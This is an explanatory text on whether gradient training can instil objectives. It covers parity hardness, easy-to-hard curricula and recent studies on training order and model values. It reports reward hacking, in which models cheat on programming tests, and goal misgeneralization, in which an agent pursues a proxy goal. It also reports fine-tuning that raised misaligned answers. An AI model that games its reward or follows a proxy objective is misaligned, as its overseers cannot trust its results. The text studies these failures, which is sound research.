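A curriculum can also do worse than a mixture. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, studied repeated rounds of training a model on its own correct answers, the same simple method that can teach a model to write out the steps of a parity. If the model answers n questions in a round with accuracy x, it gets about nx examples to train on. Ignoring small corrections, the theory guarantees an accuracy after the round of at least

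1 − K/√(nx),

where K is a constant that depends on the model and the task.

Suppose K = 10 and the initial accuracy is 30%. With 2,400 questions per round, the guaranteed accuracy rises to 63%, 74% and 76% over three rounds. With 600 questions, the guarantee falls to 25%, 19% and 7%, because fewer correct answers lead to a worse model, which then produces even fewer. In an experiment on GSM8K school problems, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 27.5% to 30.7% with 2,400 questions per round but fell to 23.5% with 600.

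Starting with easy questions gives the model more correct answers to learn from in the first round. The theory compares this with a fixed, equal mixture of all difficulty levels. The guarantee for the curriculum can disappear or become worse than that for the mixture in several situations:

- The model answers too few questions per round. On a path-finding task, the curriculum mostly began to win at between 2,000 and 3,000 questions.
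- The difficulty levels are too far apart, so the model gets too few correct answers when it moves up a level. If they are too close together, the curriculum hardly differs from the mixture.
- The initial accuracy is too low to provide enough correct answers, or so high that the guarantee cannot rise any further.

These conditions concern guarantees, so a curriculum that violates them may still work. To see what happens in practice, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on several types of mathematical problems. The full curriculum used only easy problems in the first round, medium ones in the second and hard ones in the third. Partial curricula also shifted towards harder problems but kept some of every level in each round. The table shows how many percentage points each gained or lost compared with the fixed mixture:

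| type of problem | full curriculum | best partial curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| adding and subtracting several numbers | +10.6 | +17.1 |
| multiplying and dividing several numbers | +10.5 | +12.3 |
| least common multiple | +2.7 | +1.0 |
| greatest common divisor | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| place value | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| nearest integer root | −6.6 | +2.5 |

They reported results for ten types of problems, leaving out those where the schedule made little difference or the difficulty levels were too similar. The full curriculum did better than the mixture on six types and worse on four, though two of the four losses were too small to distinguish from chance. A partial curriculum was the best schedule on nine of the ten.

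## The argument from parity hardness to limits on what objectives training can instil

Developers also rely on training to give an AI system its objective, the standard by which it chooses between actions. If gradient descent cannot learn a long parity from uniform inputs, there may be objectives that it cannot learn either. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so the version here is a reconstruction:

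1. Gradient training cannot find parity-like functions on uniform inputs in any practical amount of time.
2. Some objectives are parity-like, so a version that is almost right earns no more credit than a guess.
3. The training data for these objectives contain no easier cases.
4. The network starts without useful features and has only the labels to go on.
5. Training therefore cannot instil these objectives.

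The forum post *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that a very capable system would earn a high reward whatever its goals were, so training would not favour any particular goals. A developer could not see that failure in the training scores, but could easily see a failure to learn a parity, because the network would be right only half the time.

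### How far the premises hold

The hardness premise holds for long parities and ordinary training. The proofs by Shoshani and Shamir and by Abbe and Sandon rely on conditions such as noise and random initialisation, but length matters most in practice. Abbe and colleagues (2023) trained a network that learned a parity of 5 bits out of 100 from a million uniform examples, so an objective that depended on five hidden conditions could be learned with many examples, but one that depended on 20 would be out of reach.

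But few familiar objectives are parity-like. Suppose a verdict depends on 21 conditions. Under a parity, each violation reverses the verdict, so two violations give the same verdict as none. Most standards that people care about get steadily harder to meet as violations add up. If the verdict is favourable when at least 11 of the 21 conditions hold, each condition has a correlation of 0.18 with the verdict on uniform inputs. One or two thousand examples are then enough to identify the 21 conditions among 100 candidates.

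Rules with exceptions to exceptions usually give partial credit too, though they may look more like parities. For example, a doctor might keep a patient's secret unless it puts someone in danger, and keep it even then if that person already knows. If both facts are decided by coin flips, the doctor keeps the secret in every case without danger and in half of the cases with it. A learner can therefore notice that danger matters before it learns the rest of the rule.

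Check digits and cryptographic signatures are much more like parities, because an incomplete set of digits gives no information about whether the whole is valid. An objective such as "act only on signed instructions" includes such a rule. But the system can run a program that checks signatures, so it does not have to learn the check from examples.

The claim that there are no easier cases is hard to assess, since nobody has counted the easy cases of a real objective. Everyday situations may well provide them, because usually most conditions hold and at most one or two fail, much as in the biased inputs that reveal the relevant bits of a parity. Developers who know what they want can also write easy cases.

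A theorem supports the premise about the starting point for networks trained from scratch. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Initial Alignment between Neural Network and Target is Needed* that noisy gradient descent from independent random weights cannot learn a Boolean function in polynomial time unless the untrained network has a noticeable correlation with it. The theorem does not cover a pretrained language model, because its weights are no longer random when developers start to teach it an objective.

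Language models also get more information than labels alone, because text can describe an objective. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments, based on a written constitution of values, to pretraining documents. They later trained the model on conversations, leaving out every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model still cited that article, at 21% of its usual rate on average. A model trained without the comments never cited it.

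However, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, was less effective when the documents only described a behavior and neither they nor the fine-tuning data contained direct examples of it.

### The opposing argument from curricula

The success of curricula suggests the opposite conclusion:

1. Parities are the standard example of functions that gradient descent cannot learn.
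2. Biased inputs or a suitable curriculum make parities learnable.
3. Real training data have structure that provides similar help.
4. Hardness results therefore say nothing about real objectives.

This argument also has gaps. Random biases help far too little with long parities. A well-chosen bias would help, but nobody chooses the bias of ordinary data with a particular objective in mind.

A biased input distribution that makes parities easy to learn also makes other functions hard to learn, such as the shifted products built for that bias. Nobody is likely to design an objective this way on purpose, but developers sometimes balance a dataset until no single feature predicts the label, to stop a model from relying on shortcuts. This could remove the correlations that would have led the model to a more complex rule.

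Easy cases can also follow a different rule from hard ones, as in the Hamming mixtures, where no curriculum with a bounded number of stages works. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models. The models were fine-tuned on examples that were all appropriate in their own context, then tested in contexts where the same behavior was wrong. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on questions about gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. These experiments did not use a curriculum, but they show that training on correct labels for one kind of case can teach a model the wrong rule for another.

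Even without these gaps, the conclusion would be too strong. Curricula work because they provide partial credit, which uniform inputs do not. When Ran-Milo and colleagues left the easy problems out of their training data, a language model's accuracy on hard ones was close to chance. The hardness results therefore help identify which examples a developer needs to include.

### Vaintrob on incremental pathways

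In his LessWrong post on the subset parity problem, Dmitry Vaintrob takes a position between these two arguments. He presents the problem as a game in which one player secretly picks a random set of positions and the other commits to a network and a training method before seeing any examples. Whatever the second player chooses, the chance of reaching even 51% accuracy shrinks exponentially with the number of bits.

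Vaintrob compares the gradient to a box that displays "warmer" or "colder" when a treasure hunter presses a button. The box displays the correct answer with probability 2^−100 and otherwise picks one at random. One reader objected that a patient hunter could detect the bias by pressing the button many times, and another replied that this would take about 2^200 presses.

He explains that parities are hard to learn because a learner cannot start with a simple approximation and improve it step by step. The parity of a smaller set of bits predicts nothing about the parity of the full set. He argues that an algorithm is learnable only if it consists of simpler pieces that each reduce the error and that training can find without extraordinary luck. Staircase functions meet this condition. He applies the impossibility result to any network of polynomial size and to a wide range of training methods,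 including SGD. That is too broad, since SGD with small batches and very precise gradients can escape the lower bound.

The hardness result concerns a network that has to learn one parity from its labels. Vaintrob does not conclude from it that neural networks are weak or that it limits what language models can do. A language model has also been trained on many mathematical texts, so given examples of a parity in a prompt, it might recognize the problem and find the hidden set by linear algebra, without further gradient updates. Vaintrob regards this as learning parities through a rich curriculum, with more varied examples and a more sophisticated loss function.

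But he doubts that what models learn in this way is optimal. Parities are a clear counterexample to some researchers' view that SGD approximates ideal Bayesian learning, which weighs every possible explanation by how well it fits the data. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with even odds that the labels are coin flips or that they come from some parity of 20 out of 100 bits. After 100 noiseless examples of such a parity, the odds in its favor are more than two billion to one. An ordinary network trained on the same examples would still do no better than chance on new ones.

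Vaintrob suggests that if language models face problems like this, they probably solve them with the help of "training wheels" from their curriculum, and that the solutions may be general without being the most efficient. He calls this a soft takeaway and cautions in a footnote that modern models may not need to solve parity-like problems at all, and that the same training wheels may be necessary anyway to find optimal solutions to some important simpler problems.

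The main dispute in the comments was how common such problems are. One reader called this a crux, saying that parity seemed pathological but that it would not be surprising to find similar problems in training data. Vaintrob agreed that the question was important and was unsure of the answer. Most of the specific things researchers can discover about human thinking are highly parallel, which counts against parity-like problems being common. But the brain may also run complicated sequential computations that produce no partial results, and a language model that reconstructs human thinking would then need training wheels to learn them. Nobody in the discussion had data to settle the question.

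Other comments concern the premises about easy cases and useful features. One reader asked why the learner could not train on inputs with a single set bit. That would work, but in Vaintrob's game the other player generates the inputs at random. Another reader wondered whether a model trained on both web text and parity problems might develop an internal search procedure from the text and use it to learn the parities. This reader thought that was probably beyond current language models but possible for an architecture that can carry out more sequential steps.

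Vaintrob does not discuss objectives. His view, if applied to them, would suggest that training can often reach a workable version of an objective, though not necessarily the one that best fits the data.

### A simple rule with rare exceptions

For example, a system could learn from past decisions which invoices to pay. Known suppliers send 99% of the invoices, and the system should pay these whenever the amount matches the order. For new suppliers, the account number must also pass a check-digit test, which half of their numbers fail. For simplicity, the amounts on new suppliers' invoices always match in this example.

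The simple rule "pay if the amount matches" is right for every known supplier and for half of the new ones, so it is 99.5% accurate and makes about 500 mistakes in 100,000 invoices. If these mistakes all shared a visible feature, such as a missing address, the network could learn the exception. But if the account numbers are otherwise random, no incomplete set of the test's digits predicts which numbers fail. The network can then improve on 99.5% only by finding the whole test or by memorizing individual invoices.

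More invoices from known suppliers would not help, whatever their order, because those decisions never depend on the account number. The network would need easier examples of the test itself, such as account numbers that are mostly zeros, or worked calculations. A developer who expected a few errors in the labels might well accept 99.5% accuracy and never notice that the system had learned a different objective.

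This can happen even when the exception is easy to learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies proxy goals, which call for the same behavior as the true goal in most training situations. Suppose that total reward lies between 0 and 1, and that training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. Its theorem shows that training can then accept a policy that fully pursues the proxy, provided the two goals conflict in no more than a fraction ε of training situations. The theorem does not show that training will produce such a policy.

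In one experiment, an agent was trained to play a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" was a good proxy. When the training mazes were drawn at random, the agent kept pursuing the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of them. In another game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and placing it elsewhere in 1% of the mazes was enough to prevent the error. The agent could see the cheese, so this failure had nothing to do with parity. The two goals conflicted too rarely during training for the conflicts to matter much.

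Choosing the training mazes differently changed which goal the agent pursued. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favor mazes where the agent falls far short of the best possible score. In the corner game, all of these methods prevented the error when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere. When the most flexible method was given the exact best score for each maze, it was robust in every game at every nonzero share of such mazes tested, down to one in 100,000. When it had to estimate the best score, it did worse than random selection in a more complex game with keys and chests.

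Such a method would select more invoices from new suppliers, so the exception would be less rare. The check digits would still be hard to learn, because a partly correct rule would earn no credit, however many hard examples there were.

### Representing, predicting and acting on an objective

A network can represent an objective if some setting of its weights computes it. It predicts by the objective if its outputs on new cases match the values the objective assigns to them. It acts on the objective if its choices tend to bring about outcomes that rank highly under the objective. The hardness theorems apply only to prediction, because they limit how well a trained network's outputs can match the labels. They don't limit representation, since a small network with the right weights can compute any parity.

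Acting on an objective can be much easier than predicting whether a given input satisfies it. Suppose a system earns a reward whenever a 20-parity of 100 bits equals +1, and it can set all the bits itself. It can earn the reward by setting every bit to +1, whichever 20 bits are relevant. If the environment sets some of the relevant bits at random, this no longer works reliably. The system then has to work out the product of those bits and adjust a relevant bit that it controls. The difficulty of predicting a parity therefore limits what a system can do mainly when it must respond to circumstances it did not choose.

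A system can also use an objective to make predictions without acting on it. A language model may accurately predict what an honest accountant and a swindler would each do with the same invoice, but this ability does not determine which of them it will imitate. In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, the values learned in pretraining reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas only when the conversations used in later training matched the persona from the pretraining comments. But the team measured these choices by the probabilities the model gave to two written answers, which is still closer to prediction than to action.

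Labels may not determine which objective a model follows. One experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* fine-tuned models on data where two motivations always led to the same correct answer, then tested them on episodes where the motivations conflicted. Midtraining could steer which motivation the models followed, but small amounts of conflicting fine-tuning data undid the effect. The parity theorems do not apply here, because both motivations predict the training labels perfectly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines a related problem, in which training favors traits that the reward does not explicitly target.

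### Experiments on data order and acquired objectives

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the order of training data for a parity-like objective. Several experiments from those years tested whether order or timing affects the values and behavior of language models on more ordinary tasks.

Minder and colleagues trained models with three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The comments about values appeared throughout pretraining for one model and only in the final stage for another. Both models were trained on the same tokens overall, followed by identical training on conversations. Among 16 values, the model with early comments gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice, while the one with late comments favored learning and creativity. Early comments also reduced risky choices by 19 percentage points more than late ones. In a smaller version of the experiment,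 the difference was about 4 points.

This is fairly direct evidence that timing can change a model's values. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of order, because the model with late comments saw the annotated documents a second time as context. But late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

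Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a much smaller effect of timing. They added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. After further training on conversations and preferences, a model that had seen such documents throughout initial training chose misaligned answers 13.2% of the time. A model that had seen about a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of initial training, did so 15.2% of the time. Different tests may explain part of the gap between the studies. Many of Tice and colleagues' test questions resembled the scenarios their documents were written for, whereas Minder and colleagues used dilemmas unlike anything the comments targeted.

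The best time to add safety data can also depend on how developers generate text from the model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared adding such data from the beginning of pretraining with starting after 20% or 60% of it. A delayed start often gave the safest models with ordinary text generation, but starting at the beginning worked best with a method that discards continuations the model itself flags as harmful. An earlier start also meant more safety data, so the experiment did not vary timing alone. It measured harmful responses, which are only indirect evidence about a model's objectives.

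Two models that behave alike may still have been shaped differently by their training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models matched on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability responded differently to the same further training, depending on what they had seen late in pretraining. The order of training data hardly matters in other cases. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that changing the order of several sources of preference data altered small models about as much as rerunning the training.

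The clearest effect of order alone is on reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on programming problems that a model could pass by cheating. It compared eight orders of the same problems and recorded when hacks reached at least half of a model's attempts. The four orders chosen with the help of a simulator delayed this point by 96.6% on average compared with the four standard orders.

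Models started hacking earlier when they trained on easy problems first than under many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when cheating competes with few successful honest attempts. They measured behavior, so it is unclear whether the models had acquired a different objective or only a habit.
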